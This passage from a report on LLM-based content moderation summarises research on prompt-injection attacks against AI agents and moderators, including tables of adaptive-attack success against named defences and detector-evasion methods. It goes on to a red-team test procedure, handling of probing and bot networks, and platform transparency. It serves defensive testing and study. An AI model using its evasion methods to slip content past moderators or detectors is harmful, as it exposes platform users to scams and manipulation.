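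- Gradient attacks use a model's internal numbers to work out which changes of wording will help.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking LLM by rewarding it for attempts that come closer to success.
- Search keeps a pool of promising attempts and has an LLM rewrite them, here for up to 800 queries per target.
- Human attackers took part in a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

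The table shows results for the search attack on AgentDojo with two of the four models tested. "Old attack" is a fixed template that comes with the benchmark. The last column is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, old attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, old attack | GPT-5 Mini, search | Ordinary tasks completed by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
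| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI detector | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The old attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a team relying on it would have judged the undefended model safe. But a search-based attack succeeded against the same model in three-quarters of cases.

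The remaining five defences did no better. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but search-based attacks raised it to 96%. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded in every test against StruQ and Circuit Breakers, and in 98% of tests against RPO, a defensive prompt. They also got past Data Sentinel, a known-answer check whose developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks.

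With Gemini, PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as it did without it. Liu's results help explain the drop, as PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless tool outputs, including a message confirming a password change. The Protect AI detector reduced ordinary task completion just as much and stopped far fewer attacks.

In each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, at least one person succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favours the people, since many of them attempted each scenario and the program had one run. Only three participants tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the program did better than the other two. A platform also faces many attackers, so the collective result is more relevant.

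### Eight defences and an attack fitted to each

Earlier in 2025, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, by Zhan, Fang and colleagues, reported breaking eight defences. The paper appeared in the Findings of NAACL, a language-technology conference. It used 100 test cases in which an attacker uses text such as a review or an email to try to make an agent take a harmful action or leak private data. Without a defence, the attacks worked 56% of the time on an agent based on Vicuna-7B and 9% on one based on Llama 3 8B. Most defences lowered those rates, in one case from 56% to 12%. But attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than half the time against all eight.

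The researchers attacked detectors by searching for added text that would both steer the agent and make the detector return "harmless". One detector's catch rate fell from 61% to 1% on the Vicuna agent and to 10% on the Llama agent.

The study also shows how much it matters to fit the attack to the defence. One defence rejects text that looks like gibberish, as computer-optimised attacks often do. On Vicuna, attacks optimised without regard to this filter succeeded 24% of the time, while attacks made to read more naturally succeeded 76% of the time. Running a powerful attack from another paper is therefore not enough to make a test adaptive.

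Zhan and colleagues gave their attackers full access to the models and prompts, which few people outside a platform would have. They used small models that are now old, tested each defence alone, and didn't measure how often the defences blocked harmless text.

### How far the results carry over to moderators

Most of these experiments tested agents and chatbots, but some of the tasks resemble moderation. In the attack on Data Sentinel, the model was asked either whether a text was spam or whether its tone was positive. The attacker's added text made it answer the other question, with over 80% accuracy.

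*LongPIBench* (2026) tested prompt injections in research papers and CVs that a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, had to assess. The attack worked 96–100% of the time against five of the six defences. It worked against the other defence 56% of the time for papers and 32% for CVs. An adaptive search in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) changed the verdicts of LLM judges in up to 73.8% of attempts.

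These attackers had better feedback than a platform would give. The search program had access to the detectors' confidence scores, and the competitors could watch the agent's reasoning. But where search succeeded, it typically needed 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. If each attempt used a new ten-cent account, 110 attempts would cost $11, so an attacker could afford many more to make up for poorer feedback.

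Newer models also resist prompt injection much better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. A platform that uses a cheaper model for most of its posts can't assume the same protection.

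AI moderators are worse off than agents in one respect, because the defences that have held up best work outside the model. Ordinary code can recognise a password or a forbidden payment, but it can't tell whether a moderator's verdict of "permitted" is correct. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent, which uses fixed rules to decide which actions an agent may take. It cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and a handwritten attack designed to get around it did no better, at 2.6%, though the test was small and used a weak model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine set-ups for protecting secrets. The only one that held used ordinary code to check the model's answers before releasing them, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

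An AI moderator may have bigger weaknesses than prompt injection. In *GMP* (2026), a benchmark for content moderation, DeepSeek-v3.1 resisted direct injections but did much worse when the attack gave it a persona to adopt. In a separate task with changing rules, fake system messages made little difference to its score, which was mediocre even without them. An attacker could get past such a model without injection by posting content it misjudges.

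A platform can therefore learn little about its own moderator from the exact percentages. The large gap between old and adaptive attacks is the finding most likely to apply to other moderators.

### A test procedure

A test should start with a written description of the attacker's goal, knowledge and budget. For example, the attacker might want to keep an advert for a fake investment up for six hours, know the public policy but not the prompt, and have 200 accounts and $500. Smearing needs its own test, in which the attacker tries to get a particular permitted post removed.

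The platform should repeat the test with attackers who know the whole design. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, attacks against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B succeeded 76% of the time when the search program had no information about the defence and 95% of the time when it did. A large gap like this means a leaked design document could do serious damage.

The attackers should include people and automated search programs. People can contribute slang, cultural references and knowledge of real scams, while a program can rewrite failed posts continuously. The program should be restarted from scratch several times, because its results varied a lot between runs and usually stopped improving after 100–200 queries.

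A person should check every attack that appears to succeed. A scam advert that no longer makes sense may pass the moderator, but it won't defraud anyone. Automatic scoring can also misdirect the attacking program. One program attacking StruQ learned to score highly by repeating a string many times, which showed nothing about the defence.

The attacks need to be tested against a copy of the whole pipeline, including its image matching, thresholds, LLM, review queue and appeals. An attack succeeds only if the post is still up at the deadline, regardless of which component missed it. Every place where users can add text or pictures also needs testing, because results from one setting may not hold in another. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed, while 17.8% of first attempts worked when the model operated a graphical interface.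 Human reviewers should receive the test posts unlabelled and mixed in with ordinary ones.

Tests of single posts can't show whether a platform would notice a network, so a test team might control 100 accounts and share what it learns from each rejection across them. It could post variants of one message, report a chosen target and appeal against removals. The platform would record how many posts and accounts survived and when it first linked the accounts. If the team creates all the accounts in one office, they will share devices and network addresses, which will make them unrealistically easy to find. The platform should also run its network detector on fan clubs and petition campaigns to measure how many honest groups it flags.

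Some of the test data has to stay hidden from the people who build the defence. Holding back entire types of attack and all attacks after a certain date is better than splitting the collection at random, which will leave near-copies in both parts. Once a team has used the hidden set to choose between defences, it needs a new hidden set.

Finally, the platform should retest after any change to the model, policy, prompt or software that prepares posts. After every small edit, the team can rerun a stored list of past attacks to check that old weaknesses haven't returned. A new model or a rewritten policy needs a fresh adaptive test, because rerunning old attacks doesn't show whether new ones would work.

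### What to report

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after 100. If every attempt had independently had the same 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The lower real figures suggest that some targets were much harder than others. A platform should therefore plot success rate against number of attempts for each policy and content type, and share the results internally so that its teams can see where attackers succeed after only a few attempts.

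The cost per success should include the cost of failed campaigns. If 40 test campaigns cost $60 each and 12 succeed, the cost is $200 per success. Leaving out failures can make a defence look weaker than it is. For GPT-5 Mini with spotlighting, Nasr and colleagues report a median of 73.5 queries to the first success, but this covers only the 47% of scenarios where the search succeeded. With the failures included, the median would be over 800.

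Time to detection is measured from a campaign's first violating post until the platform recognises the campaign. The report should also give the share of campaigns the platform never detected, because an average over detected campaigns leaves out the worst cases.

Exposure is the number of times people saw the content before it was removed. A scam that stays up for two days and gets 12 views does less harm than one that gets 50,000 views in ten minutes. Testers can't show real users a working scam, so they have to estimate exposure from past attacks or from how far similar permitted posts spread.

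Evaluators should report wrongful removals separately for each language and group, and for borderline posts such as jokes about violence or news reports about scams. In *Gandalf the Red* (2025), a study of defences that protect a password, those built on GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini wrongly blocked less than 4% of ordinary prompts, but a much higher share of permitted prompts designed to be difficult.

A small test can miss a high error rate. If there are no errors in n independent cases, the true error rate could still be about 3/n. For a test of 100 permitted posts in one language, that is 3%, or 30,000 wrongful removals per million permitted posts.

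### When most accounts are real

Suppose a platform has a million accounts, of which 1%, or 10,000, are fake. Its detector has a true positive rate of 85.5% and a false positive rate of 13%, the figures that Orenstein and Birman reported for their ensemble. It catches 8,550 fake accounts and misses 1,450. It also flags 13% of the 990,000 real accounts, or 128,700. Precision is

8,550 / (8,550 + 128,700) = 6.2%

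Orenstein and Birman describe 13% as a low false positive rate. With the equal numbers of bots and people in their test, precision would be 87%.

If the platform automatically banned every flagged account, it would ban 15 real users for each fake account. If half of those real users appealed, the platform would have 64,350 honest appeals to handle, and the operators of the fake accounts could hide their own appeals among them.

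Having people review the flagged accounts prevents most of those bans but takes a lot of work. The next table assumes each review takes three minutes and shows what would happen if the platform could lower the false positive rate without catching fewer fakes.

| False positive rate | Real accounts flagged | Precision | Eight-hour review shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 128,700 | 6% | 858 |
| 1% | 9,900 | 46% | 115 |
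| 0.1% | 990 | 90% | 60 |

Even at a false positive rate of 0.1%, one automatic ban in ten would be wrong. Raising the threshold to reach that rate would normally mean catching fewer fakes, and the loss can be steep. In *From Detection to Decision* (2026), all the prompt-injection detection methods tested caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%.

Reviewers make mistakes too. If they recognise 90% of the fakes in the original queue and wrongly ban 2% of the real accounts, the platform bans 7,695 fake accounts and 2,574 real ones, so a quarter of the bans are still wrong.

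Adding a second, unrelated check before review helps more. Suppose a check for coordination flags 80% of the fake accounts and 1% of the real ones, independently of the first detector. The queue shrinks to 6,840 fake accounts and 1,287 real ones, which takes 51 shifts to review, and precision rises to 84%. The gain will be smaller if the same real accounts trigger both checks.

### Signs of a weak robustness claim

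A claim that a defence is robust deserves little confidence if it has any of these faults:

- The developers tried only one type of attack, or only familiar ones. In *PromptSleuth* (2025), several prompt-based defences flagged no harmless inputs in an easy test. In a hard one they flagged 83–90% of them and still missed 31–38% of attacks.
- There is no attempt budget, or a very small one. *SIEVE* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks raised the success rate only from 5.9% to 7.5%, but the attacking model could rewrite each attack just once.
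- Nobody fitted the attacks to the defence. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found that several published defences had skipped this step.
- There is no false positive rate. A moderator that removes everything has an attack success rate of zero.
- The test data contain far more attacks than real traffic does. In *From Detection to Decision*, 88% of the examples were attacks, which flatters any measure that depends on precision.
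- The success rate is an average over all attempts by all attackers. In one challenge in the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, only 0.4% of submissions beat MELON on a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet participants beat every challenge.
- The result is zero, but the test was small. No successes in 129 independent trials would still be consistent with a true rate of about 2.3%, and a spammer can try thousands of times.

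## Responding to probing and successful attacks

Outside attackers keep testing a live moderation system after the platform's own testers have finished, and they can learn something from every decision it makes. The Chinese operators whom OpenAI banned in June 2026 had asked ChatGPT to write or polish work reports that analysed how Facebook recommends posts and handles user reports, described repeated tests of topics and formats, and discussed keeping backup accounts.

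### Recognising a probe

A probe is a post that someone submits mainly to see how the moderator reacts. A single probe looks like any other rejected post, but a series is easier to spot if the platform links near-identical submissions from different accounts, using image hashes, shared web addresses and comparisons of meaning.

Suppose 40 new accounts each submit a version of the same scam advert over two days. The classifier gives the first a score of 0.97 and the later ones gradually lower scores, until the fortieth gets 0.49, just below the threshold for closer review. A system that judged the fortieth advert alone would let it run, but one that links it to the 39 rejected adverts can send it to a human reviewer whatever its score. Deleting posts soon after approval is also suspicious, because it may mean the author posted them only to test the classifier.

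Honest users also edit rejected posts and try again. They usually remove the claim or word that broke the rule, while an attacker keeps the offer and changes how it looks. Petitions and memes produce thousands of near-identical posts, so similarity should count as evidence of an attack only when the platform has already rejected earlier versions. Even then, it should lead to a review rather than immediate removal. Otherwise, an attacker could get a charity's real appeal taken down by posting dozens of abusive versions of it.

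### Giving attackers less to learn from

Honest users lose very little when a platform hides moderation scores, because they need to know which rule their post broke and where, and a score doesn't show either. An attacker who sees a score fall from 0.97 to 0.93 knows that the last change helped, but wouldn't know this if the platform showed only "removed" both times. Attackers can still find the threshold without scores by trial and error, but it takes them longer.

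Delaying decisions slows down attackers who learn from each attempt. The automated attackers that Jain and colleagues tested completed 15 rounds in minutes. If each verdict took six hours, 15 rounds would take almost four days. A delay does much less against someone who submits 100 different versions at once, although those versions can't build on each other's results. During the delay, the platform has to leave up posts that may be harmful or hold back posts that are probably fine. Six hours is a tolerable wait for a new advertiser's first advert but not for a comment on a football match.

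A platform could instead hide a post immediately and tell its author later. But an attacker can check from a second account whether the post is visible, so the users who don't know their posts are hidden would mostly be honest ones. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act also limits this tactic. It generally requires platforms to give the author reasons no later than the date a restriction starts, even if the restriction only makes the post less visible. It exempts deceptive high-volume commercial content, which covers a lot of spam.

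Limiting attempts per account works poorly. If each account can submit five adverts a day, an attacker needs 20 accounts to make 100 attempts in a day, and these cost about $5 at the US verification price given earlier. A limit on a group of linked accounts is harder to get around. Counting only rejected posts spares honest people who post a lot, but people whose dialect the classifier misreads will reach the limit sooner.

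Suspending accounts in batches makes it harder for an operator to work out how the platform detected them. Suppose an operator runs 200 accounts and pays for adverts from half of them with one card. If the platform suspends each of those accounts minutes after it uses the card, the cause is obvious. If the platform waits until Friday and suspends them together with accounts it found in other ways, the operator has several possible explanations. But if the batch contains only the accounts that used the card, the operator can identify the cause just as easily by comparing them with the surviving accounts. Batching therefore conceals the detection method best when the platform removes the whole network or includes accounts it detected by different means.

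Waiting leaves the accounts active for longer, but the platform can reduce the harm by not recommending their posts in the meantime. It should also have people check a sample before it acts, because a faulty rule applied to a batch will suspend many innocent users at once.

### After an attack succeeds

Suppose an advert for a fake investment gets past the LLM moderator and runs for a day before a user reports it. The platform should save a copy and then take the advert down immediately. The copy matters because the operator may delete the advert, and the next model update may make the failure impossible to reproduce. The record should include the original file and text before normalisation, the page as users saw it, the complete prompt, the model and policy versions, the model's raw answer, and the account's history. Investigators can then run the advert through the same model ten times.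 If it passes only once, the failure was partly luck, but if it passes every time, the attacker has a reliable method. They can also remove one element at a time to find which part caused the error.

Investigators can then look for variants of the attack by searching for the same web address, payment details or image, and for the same trick applied to different content. Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory started from X accounts that Meta had linked to China and found 21 more that seemed to belong to the same network. Stanford FSI's *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms* describes profile photographs stolen from LinkedIn, identical posts, and nine accounts that claimed to be in Nashville, Arkansas, a town of about 4,000 people.

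Rescoring old content can find variants that a search misses, but rescoring everything can wrongly flag a lot of permitted content. Suppose the moderator approved ten million adverts last month, 500 of them variants of the scam, and a repaired version catches 95% of the variants and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. It would flag 475 scams along with about 10,000 permitted adverts. If the platform first narrows the search to 20,000 adverts that share a feature with the original, and all 500 variants are among them, the repaired version would flag the same 475 scams but only about 20 permitted adverts. Some variants will share no obvious feature with the original, so people should also review a sample of the adverts outside that set, starting with those still getting views.

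The platform can first block the scam's web address, which takes minutes and causes few errors, but the operator can register a new address just as fast. The platform can then change the prompt, the model or the way the software reads images, which takes longer and affects many more posts. To check such a change, it can run the new moderator alongside the old one for a day without acting on the new one's decisions, and have people review the posts on which the two differ, separately for each language and group. It also needs to run a new adaptive test before it considers the problem fixed.

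Then the platform has to decide what to do about the network behind the advert. Suppose it has identified 60 accounts and suspects there are 300. Suspending the 60 stops their adverts but warns the operator, who can switch to backup accounts. Watching them for a week may lead investigators to many of the others. When people are losing money or receiving threats, the platform should suspend the known accounts right away. It can keep watching a propaganda network that hardly anyone reads, provided it limits the network's reach and sets a date by which it will act. Otherwise, it might go on collecting evidence while the network builds an audience.

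The last step is to tell the people affected. If the attack or the patch led to wrongful removals, the platform should restore the posts and cancel any penalties without waiting for appeals. It should do this quickly, because an announcement of a protest is of little use once the protest is over. The platform should also warn people who clicked on the scam advert, since some may be about to send money, and correct the false labels before they reach the next model's training data.

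### X's bot farm of 200,000 accounts

On 27 August 2026, X announced that it had identified about 200,000 accounts in a suspected Chinese bot farm, a large collection of fake accounts under common control. About 200 of them had posted about AI data centres. According to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026), the posts argued that AI strains the electricity grid and raises bills, and some included cartoons of data-centre operators getting rich at the public's expense. X described the debate as legitimate and objected to the accounts being fake, but didn't call their claims false.

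X named no accounts or operators. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* points out that it also gave no details of the connection to China, no figures for reach, and no account of what the other 199,800 accounts were doing. (The article's full headline refers to "thousands of followers", but X had published no such number.)

Darren Linvill, co-director of Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, checked part of the story by searching for an obscure hashtag from X's screenshots in a Clemson database that keeps data from suspended X accounts. TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* reports that the search returned 90 posts, all from January. He identified at least 59 accounts, none of which had any engagement. Each had posted two or three times before X suspended it. That makes at least 118 posts in total, so some of them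 probably didn't use the hashtag.

X had therefore taken down at least these accounts months before the August "takedown" was announced. Linvill called it a "non-story" and said that no real people had seen the posts. His search covers less than a third of the 200 accounts and provides no information about the rest of the bot farm.

Separate evidence supports the link to China. Linvill noticed that some posts in X's screenshots had already appeared in OpenAI's June report, which lists the same hashtag. OpenAI believed the operators were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company, working for provincial governments. It found no evidence that the campaign had spread beyond its own accounts.

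Both companies have an interest in data centres. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, told reporters that every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centres came from a technology company that wanted them built. Elon Musk, who owns X, also has AI businesses that depend on data centres. Linvill said in June, when Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) covered the claims, that his team had not found much evidence of a coordinated Chinese effort.

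Real opposition to data centres is far larger than the 200 accounts could explain. In a University of Pennsylvania survey in early August, 61% of Americans opposed new ones in their area, up 12 points from a survey in February and March. The posts Linvill found predate both surveys.

The January suspensions look like successful moderation, because X seems to have stopped the accounts before they had an audience. The case also shows how a careless patch could do more harm than the attack. Many of the posts linked to genuine local news about electricity prices. If X had trained a classifier to remove similar posts, it would also have removed the news and real residents' complaints.

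Removing a network also rarely ends its activity. *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* (Sunil, 2026) reported a further round of suspensions in October, of accounts allegedly tied to Iran, China and Russia. Two weeks later, Graphika reported that Spamouflage accounts were still active on X. In ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026), Linvill says that the operation has no chance of swaying a real political debate but has been more effective at harassing members of the Chinese diaspora. Counting likes would miss that harm, because an insult can hurt its target even if nobody else reads it.

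### What each organisation can see

DiResta (2026) explains in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* that technical records only a platform can see might convince it that a network operates from China without establishing who runs the network or whether the government directs it. An AI company can see operators' prompts only if they use its models. OpenAI found X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT had leaked their data. None of these accounts seemed to have posted text from OpenAI's models, and the company connected them to the Chinese operators through their public interactions on X.

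Outside researchers can follow an operation from one platform to another. The Stanford researchers found that a Russian-linked account called Military Wave had 54 followers on X, where it looked like a failure, while the Telegram channel of the same name had 31,230 subscribers. But outsiders usually can't see who controls an account. Graphika could not determine whether someone had hijacked the Philippine culture account or its owner had sold it, though X might be able to tell from its login records.

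Platforms also have the best evidence of reach. DiResta describes six Chinese and Iranian networks that targeted the 2022 midterms. Outside researchers were able to analyse the networks' 705,864 tweets. About 84% got no likes, but a post without likes can still have readers. Linvill's finding of no engagement has the same limitation, although the accounts that X suspended after two or three posts probably had few readers. Stanford's *Is that political post real—or a money-making scam?* reports that academics with access to Meta's data found that nearly 50 deceptive networks had reached at least 37 million Facebook users, or 15% of active US adult users, during the 2020 US elections.

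### Passing on what they find

Companies share evidence privately or by publishing lists of accounts and web addresses, but a list only helps if the recipients use it. Meta once published hundreds of accounts and domains from covert campaigns spread over 16 platforms. A week later, the Alliance for Securing Democracy found that Reddit had removed 95% of those on its service, TikTok 62%, Medium 40% and X 10%, while eleven platforms had removed none.

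In November 2023 Meta named 90 accounts on X. By mid-February X had removed four. After the Washington Post reported on the others, X suspended 81 more within about 12 days. The Stanford researchers acknowledge that X might have disagreed with Meta's findings or been unable to confirm them. A platform should check such leads itself, because a mistake by one company could otherwise get an innocent person banned everywhere. But checking 90 accounts shouldn't take three months. Formal channels don't guarantee action either. Euronews (2024) reported that researchers used the EU's official reporting system to flag 623 posts linked to a Russian campaign, and that six weeks later X had removed only one of the users behind them.

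Government agencies and universities used to take part in these exchanges. DiResta helped run the Election Integrity Partnership, a research group that monitored the 2020 US election. She writes that the State Department's Global Engagement Center sent it 15 relevant tips, and that the researchers considered nine worth raising with a platform. The platforms made their own decisions and ignored some of what they received. Sarah Rogers, an under secretary at the department, has called the arrangement "censorship-by-proxy". DiResta replies that the Center did not ask for anyone's removal in any of the tips. She is defending her own work, and a platform might feel pressure from a government tip even if it contains no explicit request. Publishing the tips and the platforms' responses after a set period would let others judge the arrangement.

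Most of that structure has gone. Stanford effectively shut its Internet Observatory in 2024 (InvestigateWest, *The University of Washington is trying to weather a storm of setbacks*). Lesser (2025), an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies think tank, wrote in December that over the previous year the US government had shut the Global Engagement Center, dismantled the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and effectively dismantled a similar centre under the Director of National Intelligence. He could no longer tell which part of the government, if any, was responsible for countering these operations. The Defense Department also cancelled the Minerva Initiative, which funded academic research (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Countering foreign influence on elections and democracy requires more—not less—research*).

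The effect is clearest in how outsiders check a platform's claims. In 2022 Twitter gave researchers the data on the six networks, and they published an analysis six days later. In 2026 Linvill had to start from a hashtag in a screenshot, partly because X chose to release no data and partly because fewer teams are left to ask for it. Clemson and Graphika still do this work, but much of the remaining evidence comes from companies reporting on their own services.

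### Secrecy and the right to contest a decision

Platforms argue that attackers will use whatever they disclose about their systems. The Chinese operators' study of Facebook supports this, though they studied it without any leaked secrets. By contrast, York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, recall the EFF's 2020 position that automated moderation should be highly transparent and easy to appeal. A user told only that they "violated our rules" can't point out what the system misread.

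The conflict is sharpest over coordinated accounts. Suppose a platform suspends a student because four accounts used the same laptop. If it gives the reason, the student can explain that the laptop belongs to a shared flat, but a real operator given the same reason would learn to use separate devices. The platform could instead give a partial explanation that the student can still contest, by naming the accounts it believes one person controls and inviting evidence that they belong to different people. A reviewer who knows about the laptop can then weigh the answer.

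Different people need different information, so a platform doesn't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. One reasonable division would be:

| Information | Affected user | Vetted researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules, and whether a machine applied them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Error rates by policy and language | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The part of a post that broke a rule | Yes | A sample of cases | No |
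| Scores, thresholds and the moderator's prompt | No | Under secure conditions | No |
| How the platform linked accounts | In general terms | Under secure conditions | Once the method is out of use |
| Posts from a removed network | Their own | Yes | Later, with small accounts' names hidden |

X says that Twitter publicly released 37 datasets on manipulation campaigns from 17 countries, with more than 200 million posts, before it limited new releases to an approved research consortium in 2022. In the public archive, Twitter used codes in place of names for accounts with fewer than 5,000 followers, which protects people it included by mistake. If 1% of a 200,000-account network were innocent, publishing the full list would falsely identify 2,000 people as foreign agents.

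Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request data from very large platforms to study systemic risks in the EU. A platform can object that a request would create significant security vulnerabilities, but it must then propose another way to provide suitable data. A regulator decides whether to change the request, so the platform can't refuse on its own by citing security.

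Researchers can answer some questions with very little data. In an interview with Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Linvill and his colleague Patrick Warren describe how they measured the spread of 11 false Russian stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. They mostly counted posts on X that mentioned him together with a word from the story, such as "yacht" or "Cartier". On average, a story made up about 8% of the conversation about him in the week after it appeared. A platform can supply such counts without revealing who posted or how its detectors work. But the method needs a distinctive word, so it wouldn't work for the data-centre campaign, whose accounts used the same words as everyone else worried about electricity bills.

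Delaying disclosure can protect a detection method while it is still useful. X waited about seven months to describe the January accounts, but published too little for anyone to check most of its claims. On a better schedule, a platform would share leads with other platforms immediately, give vetted researchers the data soon after the suspensions, and publish a report on the operation by a fixed date. If it needs longer to fix the weakness the operators exploited, it can withhold the details of that weakness and publish the rest.
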